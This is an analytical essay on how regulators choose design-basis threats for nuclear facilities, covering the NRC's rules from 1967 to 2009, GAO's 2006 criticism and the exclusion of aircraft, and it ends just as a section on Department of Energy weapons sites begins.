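# Choosing the assumed attacker: design-basis threats for hazardous facilities and large computing sites

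## What a design-basis threat is, and the first US rules

A design-basis threat (DBT) is a written description of the attacker that a facility's security must be able to defeat, including the number of people and their training, weapons and help. Regulators write DBTs for places where a successful attack could harm many people outside the site, above all nuclear power plants. Operators then plan their barriers, guards and drills around the DBT. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and has kept a DBT in its regulations since 1979. *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* defines a DBT as a general description of would-be saboteurs and thieves whom a plant must hold off "with high assurance". Related methods cover nuclear weapons sites, chemical plants, electrical substations and federal buildings. Whether any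 of these methods suits the large computing sites where companies train and run AI models is a newer question, because both the hazard and the likely attacker are different there.

The term "design basis" comes from engineering. The designers of a reactor choose a flood, an earthquake and a storm that the plant must survive. Worse events are possible, but the chosen ones give engineers loads to calculate with and limit how much protection the owner must build. A DBT does the same for security. It gives the guards a definite opponent to prepare for and limits what the operator has to pay for.

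The comparison fails because attackers can study the defence first. Raising a levee does not raise the river, but people who want to damage a plant can respond to better protection by bringing more help, waiting, or picking another target. Public versions of the DBT are vague because attackers who knew its limits would know roughly what would exceed them. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a revision in *Design Basis Threat* (2005), it kept the force size, weapons and bomb sizes in restricted documents, reasoning that publishing them could help someone plan an attack. It had asked the Congress of 1979–80 to exempt certain safeguards information from the Freedom of Information Act. As a result of this secrecy, outsiders can argue about the general wording of a DBT but cannot check the numbers.

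Floods also leave records from which hydrologists estimate how often a river will pass a given height, but there is no such record for reactor attacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained the difference in *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994), its rule on car and truck attacks. Probabilistic risk assessment, which works out accident odds from the failure rates of parts, is sound for metal fatigue in aircraft wings or corrosion in valves, because the same failure happens repeatedly and engineers can test for it. Terrorism provides no comparable data. A review group had told the agency in 1978 that nobody could estimate the probability of reactor sabotage "with any confidence", and the government's main Reactor Safety Study had left sabotage out for the same reason. Someone therefore has to choose which attacker to assume, because it can't be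 calculated from past attacks.

### The profile, and two things it is not

A full attacker profile covers number, organisation (one team or several), skill, weapons, tools, transport, inside help, intent, and willingness to die. Attackers who do not expect to leave alive need no escape route, so a plan that relies on catching them on the way out is of little use. An insider is a person with authorised access who assists an attack or carries it out alone. A passive insider only passes on information, while an active one might open a door, switch off an alarm or join the violence.

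People arguing about security often confuse a design-basis threat (DBT) with a threat assessment or an attack scenario. A threat assessment uses intelligence and police work to describe which attackers exist and what they can do. The DBT is a decision about which of those attackers the facility itself must defeat. An attack scenario then applies the DBT to a particular site, specifying the attacker's route, the order of events and the target.

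Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intelligence service's threat assessment describes groups of up to twelve people who have attacked industrial sites, and a foreign commando unit that is much more capable. The regulator then sets the DBT, which every plant must be able to defeat, as six people with rifles, hand tools, one truck and one helper on the staff. A security manager uses the DBT to work through a scenario in which those six cross a particular site to reach a particular pump. There will be dozens of other scenarios for the same six attackers.

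The assessment can include twelve attackers and the DBT only six because the regulator has decided that police or soldiers will have to help with larger groups, which are a beyond-design-basis threat. The choice of six is open to question, but better intelligence alone cannot settle it, because the right number also depends on what a private company can reasonably do.

An operator has to derive many scenarios from one DBT, or it will prepare only for the one it favours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final version of the revision proposed in 2005, explicitly requires a plan that can defeat attackers whether they come as one large group or several small ones.

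### What the defence has to do

Physical protection has four functions. Sensors and patrols detect an intrusion. A guard assesses the alarm, often by camera, since animals and weather set off alarms too. Walls, fences and locked doors delay the intruder while armed guards respond, with police as backup. The order matters because a thick door is little use if nobody knows that someone is breaking through it. Even a prompt alarm does little good if, say, the intruder needs two minutes and the guards need five. Calculating whether a defence works starts with comparing those two times.

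US reactor sites arrange these functions in rings. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes an outer buffer that the owner controls, a "protected area" inside it that is open only to some employees and monitored visitors, and a "vital area" inside that with further barriers and access rules.

Nuclear security has two aims, which require somewhat different defences. One is to prevent radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public through radiation. The other is to prevent the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. A saboteur only has to reach the right equipment and damage it, but a thief also has to get out with the material, which gives the guards a second chance to stop the attack. The harm from a successful theft, however, may come much later and far away. Power reactors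 have to defend mainly against sabotage, while the few fuel plants that handle weapons-usable material have to defend against both.

### Turkey Point and the enemy of the United States

The first US decision about attackers was which ones to exclude. Early in 1966, the utility Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, on Biscayne Bay about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit judgment that ended the dispute, records another of his arguments, which deserved more attention than it got. He wrote that the chance of an attack in 1967 was irrelevant because the plant would be running from 1970 to 2011.

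The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, did not want that debate in a licensing hearing. On 9 February 1967, a day before the hearing board took up Siegel's request, the Commission approved a draft rule that would exclude the subject from all licensing hearings. The board admitted him anyway and asked the Commission whether it should consider enemy attack. Six days later the Commission told it not to. Siegel tried to raise the matter when cross-examining the company's witnesses, but the board sustained the objections. The Commission adopted the rule that September.

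Known by its place in the federal code, 10 CFR 50.13, the rule is still in force. It frees a licence applicant from designing against attacks, sabotage included, "by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person", in the wording that the Congressional Research Service reproduces. The Commission had three reasons:

- A civilian company could not predict how an enemy would attack over the life of a plant, or design against the full range of modern weapons.
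- Defence against foreign enemies was by long tradition the work of the military, and all citizens shared its cost.
- The relevant information was largely secret, and a public hearing was a bad place to air the rest.

It added that other structures vital to the economy faced the same risk as reactors, and that the nation as a whole shared that risk.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in August 1968. As the judges understood it, the Commission believed that requiring every applicant to prove a plant safe from foreign attack for its entire life would stifle civilian nuclear power altogether. They read the Atomic Energy Act as making an applicant answer for its "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", and found no sign that Congress had also meant it to answer for whatever a foreign enemy might be able to do in 1984. The court held only that Congress had left the choice to the Commission,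 and did not decide whether the Commission had chosen well.

Some of these reasons have held up better than others. The shared-cost argument applies whatever weapon the enemy uses. The secrecy argument became much weaker once the NRC began giving operators the restricted details of a DBT while the public commented on the outline. The practicality argument is very strong for a missile but rather weak for a truck, and the industry and the NRC argued over that difference in 1994.

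### "Several persons"

The 1967 rule left many possible attackers unaddressed, and the United States took another decade to describe them. For fuel plants and shipments, it did so in March 1979, when two senior NRC officials, Minogue and Dircks (1979), asked the commissioners in *Strengthened Physical Protection Requirements for Fuel Cycle Facilities and Transportation* to approve a stricter rule for sites and transports with large quantities of weapons-usable material. That month the agency also published *Generic Adversary Characteristics Summary Report* (Stewart, 1979), a study of possible attackers whose manuscript dated from July 1978.

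No terrorist had ever attacked an American power reactor, so the agency worked by analogy. It looked at what attackers had done to other targets, and filled the gaps with judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission printed the resulting text in 2005 beside its proposed replacement. Leaving out the clauses on vehicles, the old versions for sabotage and theft compare like this:

| Attribute | Sabotage | Theft |
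|---|---|---|
| Number | "several persons" | "a small group" |
| Organisation | no mention of teams | able to operate as two or more teams |
| Skill | well trained, possibly by the military, and dedicated | the same |
| Weapons | up to hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy | the same |
| Tools | explosives and incapacitating agents, carried by hand | the same |
| Help for the outside attackers | possibly one knowledgeable insider, passive, active or both | the same |
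| Threat from inside alone | one insider, in any position | one insider, or several in a conspiracy |

The assumed thief is stronger than the saboteur, with more than one team and more than one disloyal employee. This fits the principle of requiring more protection where a successful attack would do more harm, if stealing enough material for a bomb is considered worse than damaging a reactor. Neither version mentions willingness to die.

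"Several" is vague, and the working number was secret, but critics later put it at three. Hirsch, Lochbaum and Lyman (2003) wrote in *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret* that the agency had never required plants to guard against more than three attackers or more than one insider. An article in Nuclear Engineering International gives the same figures for the 1990s, a single team of three with one passive insider, and reports that little had changed since the 1970s. This does not quite match the published rule, which also allowed for an active insider. The restricted details may have assumed a weaker threat than the public text, or the article may have simplified them, but this can't be checked without the documents.

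The same article attributes this small number to the conventional wisdom of the 1970s that the intelligence services would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people before it could act. If that was the reason, the DBT also assumed advance warning of larger attacks, which a list of the attacker's attributes would not show. A plant could be fully prepared for the attacker in its DBT and still depend on the FBI to catch larger groups in time.

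### Cars, trucks and 1993

The warning assumption also kept vehicles out of the DBT. In the mid-1970s the NRC considered requiring barriers to keep vehicles away from vital areas, but dropped the idea. In 1986 it revisited the subject and accepted that a chain-link fence would not stop a car, but concluded that armed guards would limit what the car's occupants could do. In 1988, after vehicle bombings in the Middle East, it asked for contingency plans but did not change the DBT.

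A petition to add truck bombs to the design-basis threat failed in June 1991, mostly for lack of precedent, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later account. The Commission said the United States had seen one truck bombing, in 1970, and that there had been no other vehicle bombing in the Western Hemisphere, none outside areas of civil unrest, and none against a nuclear site.

On 7 February 1993 a man drove a station wagon through the checkpoints at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and ended up 60 feet inside the turbine building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Are Reviewing Security at Nuclear Plants*. Searchers took more than four hours to find him hiding there, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Mile Island Intruder*. On 26 February a bomb in a rented vehicle exploded beneath the World Trade Center in New York.

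Ivan Selin, the NRC's chairman, thought the bombing was a much more serious challenge to the agency's reasoning than the station wagon. According to *Three Mile Island North Gate*, a page by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, he explained that the NRC had assumed terrorists could not gather and deliver enough explosives for a large vehicle bomb without federal authorities learning of it beforehand. The New York bombing had disproved that. In the final rule of August 1994, the NRC gave the station wagon more weight, maintaining that the danger of a vehicle carrying attackers was enough on its own to justify barriers.

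The rule added a four-wheel-drive vehicle to the sabotage DBT, both as transport to bring attackers and their equipment close to vital areas and as a vehicle bomb. The draft had seemed to combine these uses, and the industry's Nuclear Management and Resources Council objected. The NRC agreed to treat them as separate threats. NRC staff reviewed several hundred bombings worldwide from roughly the previous decade to determine the size of the vehicle and its bomb, and the results stayed secret. Operators had until the end of February 1996 to install barriers. The agency estimated the cost at between $290,000 and about $3 million for most of the roughly 67 sites, and at up to $3.7 million for the rest.

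The NRC staff found no sign that a vehicle attack on a reactor was coming, and the agency called such an attack "not reasonably to be expected". Utilities and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, asked how the agency could then show that the barriers were worth their price, although four of the committee's members supported the rule as prudent. The agency declined to estimate the odds of an attack. Instead, it assumed that one had taken place at an existing plant, calculated what would follow, and found that the contribution to the risk of core damage was potentially high. This seems a sensible use of the engineers' method, because pumps and pipes behave in the same way whoever damages them, but it leaves the likelihood of an attack out of the comparison of cost and benefit.

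The NRC wanted the DBT to stay some distance above its estimate of the actual threat, which was low. It called this gap the "margin of prudence" and believed that the two events of 1993 had narrowed it. Industry commenters complained, correctly, that nobody had defined the term, and the NRC replied that it had meant the phrase only as an illustration. The width of the margin remained a matter of judgement for the commissioners.

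The utilities also raised an objection that went back to the 1967 Turkey Point dispute. They argued that a truck bomb was the work of an enemy of the United States, so 10 CFR 50.13 excused them from preparing for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the earlier dispute had been about missiles from Cuba, and that putting a barrier at a safe distance was far more practical than defending against missiles. It added that anyone could obtain the vehicle, the explosives and the know-how inside the country, without a foreign sponsor.

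That reply changed what the old exclusion means in practice. The exclusion in 50.13 depends on who the attacker is, whereas a DBT lists what the attacker can do. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said explicitly that the DBT takes no account of identity, sponsorship or nationality, and that an attacker can exceed it without being an enemy of the state. The government is still responsible for defending against states, in the sense that no plant has to withstand an air force. But a guard facing a few armed people in a truck cannot know who sent them, and has to stop them regardless.

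The new rule pleased neither side. In the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Panel's Move to Upgrade A-Plant Security Draws Fire*, Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, said that fences built to the agency's existing specifications could detect a breach (the first of the four functions) but not block one (the third). Phillip Clark, whose company ran Three Mile Island, said that public safety did not require a new rule.

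The physical facts changed little between 1986 and 1994. The fences were as weak in 1986 as in 1993, and the agency knew it. The difference by 1994 was that somebody had driven through one, and somebody else had built a large bomb in the United States without anyone noticing. Waiting for such events can be defended. A regulator that cannot estimate the odds of an attack will have trouble justifying costs based on imagination alone, and the industry contested this rule even after two events. The weakness of waiting is that the old DBT is still in place when the first attack of a new kind comes, and an attacker who studies the defence has every reason to try something new.

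The rest of the 1979 list stayed the same. Commenters on the vehicle rule had also asked the NRC to assume a larger attacking force, more than one team, more than one insider, and attackers who come by water. The NRC referred these requests to a second phase of its review, and in March 1994 its staff sent the commissioners recommendations in a classified paper. The NRC added multiple teams, boats and a wider insider threat to the public sabotage rule only when it revised the rule after the attacks of September 2001.

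## How the US reactor threat was revised after 2001

The NRC did not revise the reactor DBT for nine years after the classified recommendations of March 1994. In April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it sent plant owners a revised DBT in secret orders. It did not finish the matching public rule until March 2007, so for almost four years the published regulation still described "several persons" while the plants prepared for a larger force.

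A congressional subcommittee asked for an investigation of how the NRC chose this attacker, which is why some of the process is public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, read the staff's intelligence papers, the drafts and the commissioners' votes. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the public version of GAO's findings, leaves out the numbers and the names of weapons.

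### Orders first

In February 2002 the NRC issued orders, which bind the plant owners they name immediately, without the public comment period that a rule normally needs. The orders required plants to improve security on their outer grounds, keep a minimum number of guards inside the protected area, and look for weaknesses in their computer systems, but they did not change the assumed attacker.

One requirement was that owners work out how to keep cooling the reactor core and the spent fuel if a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the plant, using equipment they already had or could readily get. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, inspections in 2002 and 2003 found that these plans differed widely between plants, and it followed up with guidance, more inspections and, in June 2006, further orders. The agency later based much of its case for leaving aircraft out of the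 DBT on these measures.

According to GAO, the orders of 29 April 2003 gave the assumed attacker more people, a wider range of weapons and equipment, and a larger vehicle bomb. Owners had a year to submit new security plans and until 29 October 2004 to carry them out. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, put the cost of all security improvements between September 2001 and June 2004 at more than $1.2 billion for 65 sites, or about $18 million a site. The NRC had expected the 1994 vehicle barriers to cost less than $4 million a site.

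### How the staff screened capabilities

The NRC collects no intelligence of its own. Its Threat Assessment Section reads reports and secure databases from the intelligence agencies, looking for any mention of nuclear plants and for weapons and methods that terrorists have learned to use elsewhere. Mentions of nuclear plants are rare, so the staff rely on information about attacks on other targets, mostly abroad, as they did in the 1970s.

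In 1999 the staff began to develop a screening procedure for deciding which of these capabilities belonged in the DBT. They first drop anything that the DBT already covers and anything more typical of a foreign army than of a terrorist group. For each capability that remains, according to GAO, they ask questions such as these:

- Have international groups, or groups active in the United States, used it, or only groups that operate in other countries?
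- Did they use it in a stable country, or during an insurgency or civil war?
- How often have terrorists used it, and can they buy it openly or on the black market?
- What was the target, how well guarded was it, and what were the attackers trying to achieve?

The question about stability reflects the staff's view that terrorists in the United States would find it harder to stay hidden and supplied than terrorists in a country at war. That is plausible, but it means the staff tend to exclude methods seen only in wars, even though people who learned them there can travel. GAO called the overall process "generally logical and well defined".

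The staff looked at the size of terrorist groups worldwide and recommended a number of attackers within the range of most known cells. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later added that the analysis covered hundreds of attacks over several years, including the few very large ones, and that the staff also studied terrorist training manuals and the small number of attacks on guarded facilities. The staff considered a higher number but rejected it because a larger cell would be more likely to be discovered before it could strike. The 1970s argument about conspiracies was the same but used a lower threshold. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting the staff's assessment, but stressed that the size of a future attack was very uncertain.

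The 2001 attacks were hard to use as data because the size of the attacking group depended on what counted as one attack. Members of the public later asked why plants did not have to defend against nineteen attackers, the number of hijackers that day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the government's official terrorism report for 2001 had counted four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted one act by four teams. If each hijacking was a separate attack, the largest group had five members rather than nineteen. The Commission's staff concluded that several cells of this kind would not necessarily all attack the same plant.

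Other parts of the profile depended even more on judgement. To set the weight each attacker could carry, the staff relied on the experience of colleagues and contractors with security backgrounds, who had to guess how much equipment attackers would give up for speed. The staff also added an attack by boat and based the size of its bomb on known terrorist boat bombs. They left out infiltration by air because terrorists had seldom used it against a fixed site.

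### The industry's objections

In January 2003 the NRC staff sent a draft to plant owners, NEI, other federal agencies and the governments of affected states. The NRC asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, what the necessary measures would cost and how long they would take. NEI objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several of the weapons, and an insider who takes part in the violence.

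NEI argued that an attack with such a large bomb was improbable, that the authorities would probably detect it, and that some sites did not own enough land to put a barrier at a safe distance. It was willing to accept a smaller bomb. The staff then reduced the assumed bomb to the size NEI had proposed, explaining that terrorists had rarely used larger ones and that including them would not be reasonable or practical.

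NEI also warned that one of the proposed weapons would make the plants' existing ballistic shielding obsolete, and that defending against another would cost $1 million to $7 million a site at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. NEI called these weapons, and the larger bomb, signs of an enemy of the United States, against whom plants have had no duty to defend since the 1967 rule. The NRC staff removed several weapons on the grounds that terrorists had rarely used them in assaults, but recommended some of the same weapons for the separate DBT that covers sites holding material for nuclear bombs. The staff's reason does not explain this difference, because how often terrorists have used a weapon does not depend on which DBT is being written. The NRC could defend the distinction by saying that a theft would do more harm and needs more capable attackers, but that is an argument about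 how much protection a target deserves, and the staff had presented the removal as a finding about terrorists.

The staff gave way to NEI on some points but kept one weapon that it had opposed, because, by their analysis, terrorists had relied on it since the 1970s. They also kept the violent insider, although NEI reported that it could find no cost-effective defence and estimated that one would cost $2 million to $8 million a site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for personnel.

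### The commissioners' vote

The staff sent its recommendations to the commissioners in April 2003, with a summary of all the comments and of NEI's cost estimates. Four commissioners were in office, and a change needed three votes. The commission accepted the staff's number of attackers and the reduced vehicle bomb. One commissioner preferred the larger bomb from the earlier draft and suggested exempting only the sites that were short of land. The majority's decision instead allowed every plant to prepare for the smaller bomb, including those with plenty of room.

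The commissioners then weakened the profile in three places. They reduced the weight each attacker could carry. They kept the active insider but added that a plant could make one less likely with a human reliability programme of background checks, drug and alcohol testing, psychological evaluation and yearly reviews by supervisors. They also removed two weapons that, in GAO's judgement, the staff had made a strong case for including. Investigators had found one in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

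The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for removing the weapons, but the commissioners gave several in their individual votes. One regarded the weapons as typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that their use had become more likely, but wanted the staff to study whether a private force could reasonably be expected to defend against them. A third wanted to include both weapons, and told GAO that he had supported one of them because he thought defending against it was affordable.

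The commissioners also clarified two smaller points about what the DBT requires of a plant. First, they agreed that there might be only a general warning of an attack, not a specific one. Second, guards do not have to "defeat" the attackers in battle, because that might require offensive tactics that the law forbids private guards to use. They only have to stop the attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. The assumption about warning is in slight tension with the chosen number of attackers, which relied on large groups being easier to detect. Both can be right if small groups escape notice and large ones do not, but nobody knows at what size that changes.

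### What GAO criticised

One of GAO's two complaints was that the same NRC staff had analysed the intelligence and collected the industry's comments at the same time, and had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. GAO said this "created the appearance" that the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the account of the threat. The NRC answered that the changes came from further analysis and several levels of internal review. It had deliberately combined the two jobs to save time after September 2001, and had since gone back to finishing the analysis before asking for comments. GAO still wanted a different office to deal with the industry, because threat assessment is continuous and the analysts would otherwise keep meeting the companies between revisions.

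GAO saw the secret documents and still alleged only an appearance, a fairly mild charge. The staff's refusal to remove the insider from the assumed threat also counts in their favour. But they said they reduced the assumed bomb's size partly because a larger one would be impractical to include, and NRC officials told GAO that the changes reflected both the intelligence and "the reasonableness of required defensive measures". By the agency's own account, then, the threat analysts were already considering what plants could manage, and the recommendation the commissioners received mixed that judgement with the evidence.

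GAO also criticized the commissioners for never defining what is reasonable for a private guard force, though it accepted that they may consider this. They had not decided whether to take into account cost or help from police and federal agencies, and had not agreed on a definition of an enemy of the United States. They had asked their lawyers for a paper on that definition, but the lawyers wrote an analysis that did not require a vote. GAO recommended explicit criteria and an indication of how to weigh them.

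Luis Reyes, the NRC's chief operating official, replied that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement, and that their votes and memoranda adequately explained their decisions. GAO answered that it wanted general criteria, not a formula, and that the votes showed commissioners applying different tests. GAO seems right. Secrecy prevents the public from judging whether a particular weapon belongs in the DBT, so published criteria for excluding weapons would have been one of the few things outsiders could examine.

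### Twelve factors from Congress

Congress intervened in August 2005. Section 651(a) of the Energy Policy Act required the NRC to revise the DBT by a public rulemaking and to consider at least twelve factors:

1. the events of 11 September 2001
2. physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats
3. attacks by several coordinated teams with many members
4. help from several employees
5. suicide attacks
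6. attacks by water and by air
7. large explosive devices and other modern weapons
8. attackers with a sophisticated knowledge of the plant
9. fires, especially long ones
10. attacks by large coordinated teams on shipments of spent fuel
11. the adequacy of plans to protect the public after an attack
12. theft or diversion of nuclear material

The 2003 orders already covered some of the factors listed in the law, including suicide attackers and assaults by water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a proposed rule in November 2005 and received 919 comments. Some commenters accused it of ignoring some of the listed factors. The NRC answered that the law required it to consider the factors, not to write each of them into the rule.

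The NRC wrote multiple groups of attackers, willingness to die, a wider insider threat and attacks by boat into the rule. Cyber attack was the only attribute it added to the proposed text after the comments, and the earlier orders had already required plants to prepare for it. The NRC treated fire as a result of an attack rather than an attribute of the attacker, which is consistent with a DBT being a description of the attacker. It left emergency planning and spent fuel shipments to other rules and orders. The remaining disputes were about the number of attackers and about aircraft. Several commenters wanted plants to withstand up to two dozen attackers in several large groups. The NRC wrote that it "agrees partially" and pointed to its new wording on groups, which contains no number.

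### The old and new wording

The rule took effect on 18 April 2007. This is how the sabotage DBT changed:

| Attribute | Before | From 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "several persons" | an "adversary force" of unstated size |
| Organisation | not mentioned | must be able to attack as one group, as several groups, as groups together with individuals, or as separate individuals; may use diversions |
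| Skill | well trained, possibly by the military, and dedicated | the same, and able to identify the equipment or places that matter |
| Willingness to die | not mentioned | "willing to kill or be killed" |
| Help for outside attackers | possibly one knowledgeable insider, active, passive or both | knowledgeable inside help, active, passive or both, with no mention of one person |
| Threat from inside alone | an insider, including an employee in any position | "an internal threat" |
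| Weapons | "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | "including" hand-held automatic weapons |
| Carried equipment | explosives and incapacitating agents | unchanged |
| Transport | a four-wheel-drive vehicle | land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bomb | in a four-wheel-drive vehicle | in any land vehicle, possibly combined with an assault |
| Boat bomb | none | included, possibly combined with an assault |
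| Cyber attack | none | included |

Some of these changes, such as the boat bomb and the combination of a bomb with an assault, describe a more dangerous attacker. Others only remove the words "several", "individual" and "up to", which indicated the upper end of the threat. The NRC found "several persons" too subjective to be useful and wanted flexibility. The new text provides that flexibility, but readers learn less from it about how strong the attackers are. The attackers' willingness to die may not be a real change either, because the NRC maintained that it had assumed this since the first DBTs.

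The design-basis threat for theft now has almost the same wording as the one for sabotage. In 1979 the public could see that the assumed thief was stronger than the assumed saboteur, but since 2007 the differences between them have been in classified guidance.

The explicit list of ways to attack replaced a phrase in the proposed rule, which described attackers operating "as one or more teams". Commenters had pointed out that a licensing board, in a 2005 case about the Catawba nuclear plant, found similar wording ambiguous because a company could read it as a choice and prepare for only one team. The NRC made the change without conceding that the phrase was ambiguous.

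The size of the attacking force, its weapons and its bombs are set out in secret "adversary characteristics documents". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can change these without a new rulemaking as long as the changes fit within the rule's public text. Citizen groups called this a secret rulemaking. The industry also objected, because the NRC could raise the requirements without formal consultation, and asked for the documents to become part of the rule. The NRC refused because that might have forced it to publish them. It described the documents as guidance with no legal force of their own. That may be legally correct, but a company would be unwise to ignore them, because the NRC had used earlier guidance of this kind to review and approve the plants' security plans.

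The Nuclear Energy Institute and plant owners received the drafts during the comment period because they needed them for planning. New Jersey and Illinois also received them, but the public did not. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had first written that the secret capabilities assigned to the attacker were "indeed substantial", but the published rule says only that the Commission believes they are "appropriate".

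### Aircraft

In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitioned the NRC to raise the DBT to match the capabilities the terrorists showed on 11 September 2001, plus a margin of safety. It also wanted plants to build shields against airliners. These "beamhenges" would be frames of interlocking steel beams and cables, intended to stand far enough from important buildings to break up an aircraft before it reached them. About 820 of the comments on the 2005 proposal supported this or a similar barrier.

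The NRC considered that it had already granted part of the petition through the proposed rule. In 2007 it rejected the rest, including the requests to require the shields and to add aircraft to the DBT.

The first part concerned stopping the aircraft, which would take military weapons such as missiles. Someone would have to identify a hostile plane and get permission to fire within a very short time, and firing could endanger people living nearby. The agency regarded this as a job for the armed forces, helped by improvements in airport and airline security since 2001. The second part concerned surviving the impact. Engineering studies of a limited number of plants had found it unlikely that a large airliner would both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. Even if that happened, the agency believed, operators would have time to respond with measures it had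 required since 2002.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007) records that four of the five commissioners approved the final rule and Gregory Jaczko approved only part of it. In an attached statement, Commissioner Edward McGaffigan noted that even the petitioners and their allies, including Public Citizen and the Union of Concerned Scientists, now agreed that defending plants with fighter planes and missiles was not a job for plant guards. They still wanted steel shields, which require neither weapons nor permission to fire.

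McGaffigan answered on procedural grounds that a DBT describes attackers and so should not specify a type of barrier. He was right about the shields, but this does not explain why the DBT omitted the aircraft. In 1994 the NRC had added the truck bomb to the DBT and left the choice of barrier to the plants. It could have added an airliner in the same way and let each owner show that its plant would survive.

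The exclusion therefore depends on the studies of what an impact would do. McGaffigan wrote that in the "vast majority" of cases an impact would cause an expensive industrial accident but release no radiation, and that existing emergency plans could handle the rest. From this he concluded that the shields would add almost no protection "at exorbitant cost". His conclusion follows if the studies are sound, but they covered only some of the plants, and the NRC was still planning more studies when it published the rule.

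Public Citizen and others challenged the rule in the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the court rejected the challenge, holding that the Commission had not acted arbitrarily or unlawfully in leaving air attacks out of the DBT. As in the Turkey Point case, the judges did not rule on whether the choice was wise.

In June 2009 the NRC adopted a separate rule for new reactors, 10 CFR 50.150. Applicants must analyse the impact of a large commercial aircraft on their design. They must show that, with less reliance on operator action, the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would stay cooled or its pool would hold. The rule treats the crash as a beyond-design-basis event, so guards have no duty to prevent it, and old and new reactors have the same DBT. The rule does not apply to the designs of reactors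 that were already running. An engineer can thicken a wall or separate two cooling systems fairly cheaply at the design stage, but making these changes at a finished plant is much harder.

### May feasibility and cost shape the attacker?

The 2007 rule defines its limit as the largest threat against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend. Critics suspected that this limit was based on what was affordable. They argued that the law bars the NRC from considering cost when a measure is necessary for public safety, and that the government should take over the guards' job if private guards could not handle a real threat. The industry held that the limit was correct and that defending against larger threats was a matter of national defence.

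The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed with the critics that it could not legally consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, as a court had ruled in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* in 1987. But it denied having done so. It said it had relied on threat assessments, its experience and the legal limits on what private guards may carry. It said cost could affect only the details of how plants comply, which it sets out in the secret guidance.

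That denial is hard to reconcile with GAO's findings about 2003. The NRC had asked the industry for cost estimates, the commissioners had a summary of them when they voted, and one commissioner cited affordability as a reason for his position. The commissioners also ordered a study of what it would cost to defend against one of the weapons they had just removed. None of this proves that cost decided the outcome, and the NRC told GAO that it routinely analyses the costs of new rules. But the denial concerns the public text of the 2007 rule, which largely restates the 2003 orders without the numbers that make a defence expensive.

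The claim that cost played no part was also useful to the NRC. The agency normally has to justify new burdens on existing plants with a cost-benefit analysis, but not when it is redefining adequate protection, and it used that exception in 2007. This spared it another argument like the one in 1994 over the price of vehicle barriers. Nobody had to publish what it would have cost to defend against a stronger or weaker attacker.

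There is a stronger case for considering feasibility than cost when setting the DBT. Guards cannot be blamed for losing to attackers they could resist only with weapons the law denies them, and a requirement that no plant can meet does not make anyone safer. But what is feasible can change. The Energy Policy Act allowed the NRC to authorise heavier weapons for guards, and the agency accepted that better means of defence might one day justify a stronger DBT. If so, the strength of the assumed attacker depends partly on which weapons Congress lets guards carry, a factor unrelated to terrorists' capabilities.

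Basing the DBT on what a guard force can manage also leaves open whether the remaining danger is acceptable and who should deal with it. McGaffigan thought that the plants had plenty of defensive capacity in reserve. They employed about 8,000 security officers at 64 sites, which he calculated as roughly 25 on each shift, in protected positions behind several barriers. He argued that attackers would probably need several times as many people to be confident of success, and that a group that large would risk discovery while it trained. This is a reasonable argument about averages, but it was a commissioner's judgement, not a test result. The NRC's mock attacks used the number of attackers in the DBT, and GAO reported in 2006 that the Commission had only recently approved voluntary exercises with stronger attackers.

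Commenters asked the NRC to state where the owner's responsibility ends and the government's begins. It replied that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable" and that everyone should plan to respond together. It also rejected replacing private guards with federal ones, because that would take more than 7,000 guards, could cost the government more than an extra $1 billion a year, and would give each plant two chains of command in an emergency. Those are good reasons to keep private guards, but they don't settle who is supposed to stop attackers with the two weapons that the commissioners removed in 2003. A regulator can defend leaving a weapon out because private guards cannot counter it, provided that it records the weapon as a real threat and names who is responsible for dealing with it. If it records the weapon as too rare to matter, no other agency has a reason to prepare.

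## How the US Department of Energy set the threat for nuclear weapons sites

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories and factories that design, build and dismantle American nuclear weapons, and it writes the DBT that their guards must be able to defeat. Contractors run the sites and employ most of the guards, but DOE pays for them. The department revised its DBT in the same years as the NRC, and its officials argued about the cost even though there was no industry to object to it.

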